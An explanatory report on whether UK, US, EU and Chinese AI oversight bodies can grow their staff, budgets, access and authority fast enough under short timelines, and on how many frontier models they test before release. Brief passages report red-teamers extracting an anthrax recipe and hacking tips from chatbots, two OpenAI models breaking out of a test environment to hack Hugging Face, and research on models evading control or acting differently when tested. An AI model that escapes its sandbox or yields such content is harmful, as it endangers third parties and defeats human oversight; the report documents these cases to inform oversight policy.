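# Whether State AI Capacity Can Grow Fast Enough Under Short Timelines

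## What state AI capacity is and why timelines matter

State AI capacity is a government's ability to understand, test and act on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 several governments have created public bodies to do this, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a US centre inside the Department of Commerce, and the European Commission's AI Office. China gave much of the job to an existing internet regulator. The Western bodies are small compared with the companies they study, and those companies' models improve from month to month. If AI is about to change economies as deeply as the industrial revolution did, governments have only a few years to build the ability to oversee it. Whether they can do so in time depends partly on these bodies and partly on how soon the change comes.

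Governments have overseen older industries for decades. The US car safety regulator, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses the results to write national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with AI, where the US government has relied on companies' voluntary promises to share details of their models.

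### Frontier models and testing before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its date. The frontier moves, so a government that has tested this year's best models has to test new ones next year. Legal definitions also cover somewhat different sets of models. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability passes a threshold in a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and, as adopted in 2024, presumes that risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A fairly small model that was very good at hacking could meet the American definition without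 triggering the European presumption.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. The developer gives the testers a finished or nearly finished version. They look for the most harmful things it can do and report back to the developer, which may then change the model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe.

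That exercise tested safeguards, the measures meant to make a model refuse. Other tests measure what a model can do at all. In one AISI test, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Both kinds of test depend on elicitation, the work testers do with prompts, tools and computing power to get the most out of a model, so a hurried test can make a dangerous model look safe.

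A model's "release" can mean its public launch or an earlier handover to selected partners. The American order offers the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer passes it to other "trusted partners", which may happen long before the public launch. Some danger arises before either date. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The models were taking one of OpenAI's own evaluations, a stage that governments can easily miss if they schedule outside testing around a launch date.

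### The six parts of capacity

State AI capacity consists of staff, money, computing power, access to models, legal authority and speed. A government can have any one of these and lack the others, so headcount or budget alone is a poor measure of capacity.

State AI capacity includes staff who can run tests and interpret the results. In spring 2026, AISI's red team, a group that simulates attacks, got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give out hacking tips after about six hours. The team could then only tell the company, because AISI has no regulatory power.

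Governments can move money more easily than people. The AI Security Institute says it directs more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which pays for useful work but adds no testers to its own teams.

The tests need computing power. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme of more than £1.5 billion, but it may have no model to run on those machines if a developer keeps its model on its own servers.

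Access means being able to use a model and, in deeper forms, to inspect its weights (the numbers set during training) or its training records. A government sometimes has access to a model's weights without having authority over its developer. For example, the US centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American testers could examine the model as closely as they liked, but they had no say over the company or the release.

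Authority is the legal power to demand, forbid or punish. The EU's AI Office gained considerable authority on 2 August 2026, when the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, Stan reports. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. The breach came shortly before the new powers took effect, so it doesn't clearly show how well they work.

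Speed covers the time from getting a model to reaching a finding, and from reaching a finding to acting on it. AISI reached findings quickly in April 2026, when it published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability. AISI could not act on its findings by itself, since any restriction on the model was Anthropic's choice.

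### Four government bodies

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, mainly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. It also studies whether models manipulate people, evade human control or behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers cooperate voluntarily and decide what to share. The institute claims privileged access to their "development approaches", while The New York Times reports that its researchers get no information about how companies train the top models. The two accounts may refer to different levels of detail.

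The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The new wording matches Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the name does not mean that the centre tests superhuman machines. This report uses CAISI, still the most familiar abbreviation, for all three periods.

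NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and examining foreign models for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors. CAISI is also tasked with resisting foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, which has little to do with testing. It cannot compel a company to do anything, and the executive order of June 2026 expressly declines to authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. The order also leaves the classified cyber tests to other agencies and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST, so counting CAISI alone understates the US government's capacity. One joint testing taskforce led by CAISI drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026.

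The EU's AI Office has legal power to compel AI providers to cooperate. The European Commission set it up inside one of its own departments rather than as an independent agency. Under the AI Act, the office may demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and fine the provider (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its sale. Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*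 (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator from August 2. That is a fair description of its legal powers but harder to defend as a description of its testing, because the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, only one of which is for AI safety, and several of the others promote the use of AI.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator, responsible for online content, data and AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file the service with the CAC before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could sway opinion. This review has focused on what a service might write, especially about politically sensitive subjects, and passing it shows rather little about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

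### Transformative AI and short timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating most research. The definition is based on real-world effects, so a model could top every benchmark and still not be transformative for a while. Forecasters with short timelines think such AI is likely within about one to five years. Others expect it to take decades.

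A government with decades to prepare for transformative AI can train evaluators, pass laws and amend them as problems appear, but one with only three years will have to rely on roughly the institutions it has now, plus whatever it can add quickly. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to the governments that must respond to it keeps her up at night. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, the frontier may move fastest in the years when governments most need to catch up.

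### Three quantities to compare

The question of whether state AI capacity can grow fast enough comes down to three quantities:

- the capacity a government has now, and how fast it is growing
- the requirement, meaning the staff, money, access and authority that a stated level of oversight would need
- the time left before transformative AI arrives

A simple model shows how they fit together. Let a body have capacity C, doubling every d years, and let the requirement be R. Growth then takes d × log₂(R/C) years to close the gap. Before any of that growth comes the lead time L, the delay between a decision to expand and the point at which the expansion does useful work. The body gets there in time if

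L + d × log₂(R/C) ≤ T,

where T is the time left. Take invented figures: a requirement eight times present capacity, a doubling every two years and a lead time of one year. Eight times is three doublings, so the body needs seven years. With ten years left it succeeds comfortably. With three years left it has time for one doubling and ends up with a quarter of what it needs.

The requirement may also grow as models become more numerous and harder to test. If the requirement doubles every four years while capacity doubles every two, the six years of growth in the example become twelve, not counting the lead time. If the requirement doubles as fast as capacity, capacity never catches up.

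Lead times in this field can be long. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties of general-purpose model providers began a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, more than two years after the law entered into force. That delay is more than two-fifths of a five-year timeline and longer than an entire one-year timeline.

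The model's main weakness is that it treats capacity as a single number. The six parts do not substitute well for one another, so doubling the number of evaluators achieves little if developers refuse access. The parts also grow at different speeds, since staff numbers tend to rise gradually while legal authority can take effect in a day, as it did in Brussels. A safer approach is to compare part by part and expect the scarcest part to set the limit.

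The answer therefore differs between governments. AISI has skilled people and good relations with developers, but it would need a new law to stop a release. The AI Office has the legal power but would need many more evaluators. Most of the leading Western developers are in the United States, so the obstacle to compelling them there is mainly political. Other countries depend more on developers' goodwill. AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and a country that developers exclude cannot make up for the lack of access by spending more.

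The capacity a state needs depends as much on the task as on the country. A small team with ordinary access can show that a chatbot's safeguards fail. Testers probably need to know how a company trained a model to judge whether it would resist human control, and a government needs authority to prevent a release. The same body may already meet the first requirement and be years away from meeting the last. People also disagree about how much of this work the state should do. Sunak says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", while President Trump in September 2026 asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". Someone who trusts companies to test themselves will require much less of government and will consider the present bodies closer to adequate.

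Judging whether state AI capacity can grow fast enough starts with counting current staff and funding, and then the frontier models that governments actually test before release. The next step is to estimate what oversight of transformative AI would require and how much time remains, then compare projected growth at the current rate with both. Capacity could fall short of this projection because of hiring difficulties, political interference, and dependence on developers for access. It could also exceed the projection through standardised review like China's, a rush to expand after a serious incident, or AI tools that let a small team do the work of a large one.

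## Counting staff and money, 2023 to 2026

AISI, with about 100 staff and £66 million a year, is by far the largest of the Western bodies that test frontier models. Congress gives its American counterpart, CAISI, $10 million a year, and the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in August 2026. Reputable sources from the past eighteen months give AISI's funding as £66 million, £120 million, £240 million and £360 million. All four figures are correct, but they cover different periods, and the £120 million is in addition to an existing budget.

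### Making the figures comparable

The most useful figure is the money a government has committed to the testing body for one financial year. Multi-year totals need dividing by the number of years. A president's request or a committee's recommendation does not count until the legislature passes it. Free computing power and model credits belong in a separate column because they can't be used to pay salaries. Money for neighbouring units also belongs in a separate column, even when a minister announces it in the same speech.

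Mixing up multi-year totals and yearly sums distorts comparisons the most. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that £360 million of government money (about $480 million) backed AISI, and in the same sentence that the US centre would receive about $10 million that year. AISI reports its own funding as £66 million per financial year, so the £360 million must cover several years. The yearly ratio is therefore about 9 to 1, not the 48 to 1 that results from dividing the newspaper's first figure by its second.

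That calculation needs an exchange rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026, or $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million. Britain's financial year also runs from April to March and the American federal year from October to September, so "2026" in the two countries overlaps for only six months. This hardly matters while budgets are flat, but it can make a new grant look half a year earlier or later than it was.

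Some comparisons also adjust for the size of the state. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on CAISI, 85 times the present appropriation, if it gave the centre the same share of total government spending as Britain gives AISI. The share of spending is a good measure of how much priority each government gives to the work, but the cash figure is a better measure of capacity because a thorough test of a frontier model costs roughly the same in London and Washington.

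Staff numbers need a date and a definition. Some bodies publish the number of technical staff, while others count everyone on the payroll, including people who don't design or run tests. IFP mentions that CAISI could borrow staff from partner agencies that keep paying their salaries, which would raise the centre's headcount but not its budget. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI, and a total of federal spending on AI testing might then count the same dollars twice.

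### The UK from 2023 to mid-2026

The British series starts in April 2023, when the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By November it had turned the taskforce into AISI. The £100 million was start-up money, with no direct equivalent in later annual budgets. Assuming it covered the two financial years to March 2025, it averaged £50 million a year, but if hiring was slow in the first year, the taskforce would have spent much less than that at the start and more later.

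The next large award came in the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and their capital budgets for four. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI's parent department got £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for AISI. AISI's share comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four.

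The AI Security Institute's own figure of £66 million a year falls between the two. It probably refers to the same funding, perhaps with some money left over from earlier awards or with more of the spending in later years. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, in line with the four-year reading of the Spending Review. The differences between £60 million, £66 million and £80 million are small next to the gap with the US. £66 million is the best single figure because it comes from the institute itself and is stated as an annual amount.

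The New York Times's figure of £360 million is harder to explain. It may be a running total of everything promised since 2023, because the start-up money and the Spending Review award together make £340 million and some smaller award could account for the rest. It also equals the £240 million from the Spending Review plus the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026, but the newspaper published its figure about five months before that announcement. Either way, the figure does not belong in a yearly series.

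Grants are easy to count twice. Any of AISI's £15 million in grants that comes from its own budget is already included in the £66 million. The institute also supports the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems do what their operators intend. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, described the project as a funding consortium that distributes up to £27 million. Because the money comes from several funders, the £27 million is a fair measure of the project but overstates what AISI spends on it.

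Counting computing power can distort the total far more. AISI has priority access to the £1.5 billion programme, which also serves other researchers. Adding the programme's whole cost to AISI's funding would make that funding look more than 20 times as large as it is.

### How many people work at AISI

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it also lists policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported that it had roughly 100 employees in total. These figures conflict unless the newspaper rounded down or used an older number.

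IFP's work on CAISI helps show how much the disagreement matters. Its cost estimates use a ratio of six to ten technical staff for each support worker, which IFP says is in line with AISI and with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If AISI has 100 technical staff, the ratio implies 110 to 117 people in total. If it has 100 people in total, about 86 to 91 of them are technical. IFP treats policy teams separately from support, so the true total could be higher than 117.

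The choice between the two sources therefore changes the number of testers by perhaps 15%. An error of that size is tolerable when comparing AISI with a body a third as large, but it is more serious when measuring year-to-year growth, because switching from counting technical staff to counting all staff would look like a year of decent hiring. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the institute had been growing its team of researchers, engineers, policy specialists and operators. He gave no number, so his review supports a rise in 2025 but doesn't show its size.

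Dividing £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, several times the cost of even a well-paid government researcher. Much of the budget must therefore go to things such as grants, contractors, computing and support staff, so a larger budget won't necessarily bring a proportional increase in testers.

### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced more money for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes "an additional £120 million investment" for research, technical standards and testing new systems. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, though it gave periods for smaller items in the same package. It promised £10 million "per year" for studying AI's effects on jobs, and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan,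 2026) reports £23 million "over three years" for an AI Economics Institute.

AISI's annual budget depends heavily on how many years the award is spread over. Over two years, the award adds £60 million a year, raising the budget from £66 million to £126 million. Over three, it adds £40 million a year, for an annual total of £106 million, and over four, it adds £30 million, for a total of £96 million. Spending it all in one year would be an odd way to fund research staff, because the budget would nearly triple and then fall back.

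Extra money that starts in April 2027 seems most likely to last two or three years, because existing spending plans run to March 2029 for day-to-day costs and March 2030 for capital. Government accounts class much research as capital. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) schedules a new spending review for 2027, at which ministers could extend the extra money, make it part of a new baseline or let it lapse. The central assumption here is three years, with a range of two to four.

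If AISI kept spending £660,000 per technical employee, another £40 million a year would pay for about 60 more. AISI could instead spend the money on larger tests and hire very few people.

A news article on the package, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), lists £120 million for AISI without mentioning that this is additional funding, so a reader could easily take it for the institute's whole budget. The article's headline total is more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. About one-sixth of that goes to AISI, and much of the rest supports cyber defence, biosecurity and investment in AI companies.

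The £40 million National Agentic Security Unit is closer to AISI's work. Koopman describes its job as detecting AI systems that operate outside their intended controls and responding to incidents. This counts as state AI capacity, so AISI's figures alone will understate British capacity once the unit is running. The unit belongs on a separate line because it is operational and has a different task, and because the government had only just announced it in October 2026.

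The new AI Biosecurity Lab is a weaker candidate for the count, because it will use AI to detect and track biological threats rather than test whether a model could help someone make one. The government is putting in £100 million. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reports that the lab will operate as an independent non-profit organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in computing power, model credits and technical support. The companies presumably value the credits at the prices they charge customers, which may be well above the cost of providing the service. The lab can use the credits to run those companies' models, but not to hire biologists.

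### The US: $10 million, $15 million or $27 million

Congress first set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024. According to IFP, it appropriated up to the same amount for CAISI in fiscal 2026, and in November 2026 ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

Some sources put the budget at $15 million, because CAISI also had a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for technology projects at government agencies, lent it $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026 together. IFP counts half of the loan in each year. For fiscal 2026 that makes

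$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million.

The fund lent the money mainly for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing best practice for federal agencies, which is narrower than CAISI's whole mission. IFP includes it because this work overlaps heavily with what the Trump administration has asked of the centre. That seems right for measuring what CAISI could spend in fiscal 2026, but the $10 million is a better measure of its lasting support, since the loan covered only two years. Without a replacement, CAISI's money falls by a third in fiscal 2027, even though its appropriation has not changed.

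The third figure, $27 million, is the president's request to Congress for fiscal 2027. IFP breaks it down into an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The administration prepared the request before the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it does not reflect any alarm over their hacking ability. The request would be a substantial increase, but it is less than a third of the $84 million IFP thinks the centre needs for all its assigned work.

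After a request, committees in each chamber recommend amounts, both chambers have to pass the same bill, and the president signs it. At the committee stage, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the two departments and a group of science agencies. Its support for AI research at NIST is also a recommendation. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. When ABC News reported the $10 million allocation five weeks later, the larger sum still counted only as a request in any measure of current capacity.

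The $27 million is also part of a $173 million request for NIST's work on measuring and setting standards for important new technologies. Only about 16% of that is for CAISI, so an article about "$173 million for emerging technology standards" could be accurate and still mislead anyone interested in frontier testing.

CAISI's headcount is harder to establish than its budget, but it can be roughly estimated from the budget. IFP assumes an all-in cost of about $350,000 per employee, based on a salary of $195,200 and NIST's usual overheads. It adds 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% of the subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Total spending per employee is therefore about $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or $454,000. On that basis, $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33.

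The same formula gives AISI about 195 people, well above the 100 or so that the published sources support. IFP was pricing a planned organisation, and a real one may spend more on outside research and computing. If CAISI spent as much per employee as AISI spends per technical employee, about $890,000, then $10 million would pay for only 11 people and $15 million for 17. A reasonable range for fiscal 2026 is therefore 17 to 33 people, or 11 to 22 on the appropriation alone. These ranges estimate how many people the money can support. Borrowed staff could raise the actual number, while the departures reported by ABC News would lower it.

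### The EU AI Office and smaller institutes

Only some of the staff in the European Commission's AI Office test models, so the office's total headcount overstates how many people do that work. In May 2024 the Commission said it planned for the office to employ more than 140 people, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technical experts. The model evaluation unit has 36 people, about a quarter of the planned total.

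Even the 36 people in the EU unit may include some who do little testing, so they should be compared with AISI's whole staff, which is about three times as large. The rest of the AI Office still contributes to oversight, because a regulator that can fine companies needs lawyers to draft requests and defend its decisions in court. AISI needs fewer lawyers.

The AI Office's spending is hard to compare in this way because its parent department also pays for research programmes and for promoting the use of AI. The total for everything labelled AI would be very large and have little relation to testing, so headcount is the better measure for the EU.

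Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. It shares the acronym CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so someone searching for "CAISI budget" could mistake the Canadian figure for the American one.

Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute in 2024. The government had announced S$50 million for the centre two years earlier, when its work was broader and included technologies for protecting personal data. Counting all S$50 million as new spending on AI safety would therefore overstate Singapore's growth.

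Japan and South Korea opened institutes in 2024, also inside existing public organisations, with Japan's in an agency that promotes information technology and South Korea's in an electronics research institute. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network that shares work among universities and other partners. In all three countries, the staff count depends on how one counts people employed by the host or a partner. A professor who spends one day a week on an evaluation could be counted in an official total as one person, as a fifth of a person or not at all. Until the institutes publish full-time equivalents, which count two half-time employees as one person, their figures are of little use for comparing them with AISI or CAISI.

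### Growth rates and plateaus

The table below puts the usable figures on a yearly basis. It leaves out computing power, model credits, money for neighbouring units, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, where AI review is only one job among many.

| Body | Date | Staff | Money per year | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK taskforce, then AISI | 2023–25 | more than 30 technical (May 2024) | £50m | £100m start-up money, assumed to cover two years |
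| AISI | 2026 | about 100; sources differ on whether this means technical staff or everyone | £66m ($89m) | AISI's own annual figure |
| AISI | from April 2027 | no figure | £106m (£96m–£126m) | £66m plus £120m over three years (two to four) |
| US AI Safety Institute | fiscal 2024 | no figure | up to $10m | appropriation |
| CAISI | fiscal 2026 | 17–33 (estimate) | $15m | appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
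| CAISI | fiscal 2027, as of November | 11–22 (estimate) | $10m | allocation; the president requested $27m |
| EU AI Office, evaluation unit | August 2026 | 36 | no separate figure | headcount |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | from November 2024 | no figure | C$10m | C$50m over five years |

AISI's technical staff grew fastest. When the British government announced a San Francisco office for the institute in May 2024, it said the London team had more than 30 technical staff. Two years later the number was between 86 and just over 100, depending on the source. The staff therefore grew roughly 70% to 80% a year, doubling every 14 to 16 months. The starting figure is a minimum, so the true rate could be a little lower.

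The institute's budget grew much more slowly than its staff. It rose from £50 million a year, centred on April 2024, to £66 million in 2026–27. That is about 12% a year, and at that rate the budget would take six years to double. The institute had most of its money before it had most of its staff, so in its first years it was filling posts it could already afford. Once those posts are full, staff can grow quickly only if the budget does, or if the institute spends less on grants and computing.

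The effect of the £120 million on the British trend depends on how many years the award covers. If it covers three, funding grows by an average of about 24% a year from the taskforce's first years to 2027–28, a rate that doubles it in just over three years. The average is 30% if the award covers two years and 20% if it covers four. But the increase comes all at once: in the three-year case, AISI's budget rises by about 60% in April 2027 and then stays at £106 million until 2030, unless the 2027 spending review adds to it. Projecting the average growth rate forward would therefore assume yearly increases that the government has not funded.

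American funding has been flat from the start. The appropriation was the same in fiscal 2026 as in fiscal 2024, and inflation has reduced what it buys. Including the loan, CAISI's funding rose to $15 million and has fallen back to $10 million. If Congress grants the full request, funding will be 2.7 times the fiscal 2026 appropriation, or 1.8 times that year's total with the loan. The second ratio is the better guide to how much more work the centre could do.

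Canada's funding is flat at C$10 million a year because the government fixed the five-year total in advance. The EU unit has only one dated headcount, 36, so its growth rate cannot be calculated. The 140 people planned in 2024 were for the whole AI Office, and using that number as an earlier headcount would make the unit appear to have shrunk by three-quarters when it may well have grown.

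## Counting how many frontier models governments test before release

Of 20 prominent AI models released between January 2025 and September 2026, the British and American governments probably tested 8 (40%) before release. Among the 11 leading American models in that set, they probably tested 6 (55%). Public evidence firmly establishes only four of these tests, so both figures are best guesses. Neither figure measures the quality of the tests, since a quick check of a finished chatbot counts the same as a month of testing on a version without safeguards.

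### Rules for the count

Coverage is the share of frontier releases that a government tested first:

coverage = releases tested beforehand ÷ all releases counted

Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases to count. Claude Sonnet 5 looks like a major release, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that it does not advance the company's frontier. A rule that ignored minor versions would have missed Claude Fable 5.1, which the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the most capable public model in the world at its release.

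A model released under two names counts once here, because the underlying abilities are the same. For example, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 goes to a few trusted partners with those blocks lifted.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model, whatever its name, as one with a higher estimated capability than any earlier model from the same country. Applying this definition requires CAISI's test scores for every model, so an outside count has to use a rougher definition. The wide count below covers a selection of 20 well-known releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot), including some mid-range models. The narrow count keeps only the American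 models that were their developer's most capable at release. It assumes that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not outperform the larger models their makers already offered. Adding every minor release would probably lower the wide figure.

A model's release date is the first day the public could use it, or the day selected partners got access if it was never released to the public. A test counts if AISI or an American agency ran it before that date. China's filing review does not count, because it mainly checks what a service will write.

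The best evidence of when a government tested a model is often the developer's system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks that sometimes names outside testers. AISI and CAISI also publish some of their results. An agreement between a government and a developer is much weaker evidence, since it shows that testing was possible but not that anyone tested a particular model.

### What AISI and CAISI have reported

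By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to Beaumont. It had been testing for about two years, so it averaged roughly 15 models a year. Beaumont did not say how many it had tested before release. The 30 almost certainly include open-weight models, because AISI was comparing those with closed models throughout 2025.

CAISI's total is larger, but it is a count of evaluations rather than models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. A model that CAISI tested once for hacking and once for biology might be counted twice, so the total could cover fewer models than AISI's 30.

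The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with voluntary testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that both were continuing under updated terms. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. The five companies did not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

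AISI's publications help more with individual models. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint "pre-deployment" evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Many later summaries name a model without saying when AISI received it, which makes the timing harder to work out. AISI's list of posts, as of late October 2026, names no Google, xAI or Meta model, even though Google announced in November 2025 that AISI got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. A model's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that AISI did not test it.

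### The result for 20 releases

The table sorts the releases by the evidence that the British or American government tested them. An asterisk marks a model that appears only in the wide count.

| Evidence | Releases | Wide | Narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested before release | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Probably tested before release | Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5/Mythos 5, Sonnet 5\*, Opus 5\* | 4 | 2 |
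| Unclear | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1/Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5\*, GPT-6 Sol\*, GPT-6 Luna\* | 6 | 3 |
| Tested only after release | DeepSeek R1\*, DeepSeek V4 Pro\*, GLM-5.2\*, Kimi K3\* | 4 | 0 |
| No government test on record | Grok 4, Llama 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 11 |

AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, and OpenAI gave both AISI and CAISI early access to GPT-5. The US government had been previewing GPT-5.6 for about a month when OpenAI released it to a small group of customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

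The four Anthropic models in the "probably" row are there by inference. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model whose pre-release evaluations did not include AISI. If that is right, AISI took part in evaluating the earlier models. This inference is fairly safe for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It is weaker for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 because the claim may refer only to Anthropic's flagship models, and neither of these was its most capable.

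AISI published results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it is unclear from its summaries whether it tested them before release. The other entries in the "unclear" row result from a dispute over who should test first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were then released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Those authorities may have finished testing before the launch, in which case the models belong among the successes, but no public account establishes whether they did.

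The wide count gives 4 out of 20 (20%) on firm evidence alone. Including the probable cases raises it to 8 out of 20 (40%), and if governments also tested all six unclear models in time, it reaches 70%. On the same three assumptions, the narrow count gives 4 out of 11 (36%), 6 out of 11 (55%) and 9 out of 11 (82%). Dropping only the mid-range models leaves the middle estimate at 40% (6 out of 15), so the rise to 55% comes entirely from leaving out the four Chinese models.

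AISI's own coverage changed abruptly in September 2026. It had apparently been testing Anthropic's main models routinely and then, if the reports are right, missed four releases from two companies within weeks. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. By 2 December AISI was again publishing findings from pre-deployment testing, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These changes had little to do with the institute's staff or budget, so a projection of either would not have predicted them.

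### GLM-5.2, a model tested after release

All four Chinese models in the table have open weights or reached Western testers only after their public release. The dates are clearest for GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. Anyone could therefore run the model for 22 days before CAISI finished testing it, and for 31 days before the public could read the results.

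CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on servers it rented and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that the setup worked. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models and found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI also used ten of those tasks to test safeguards, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

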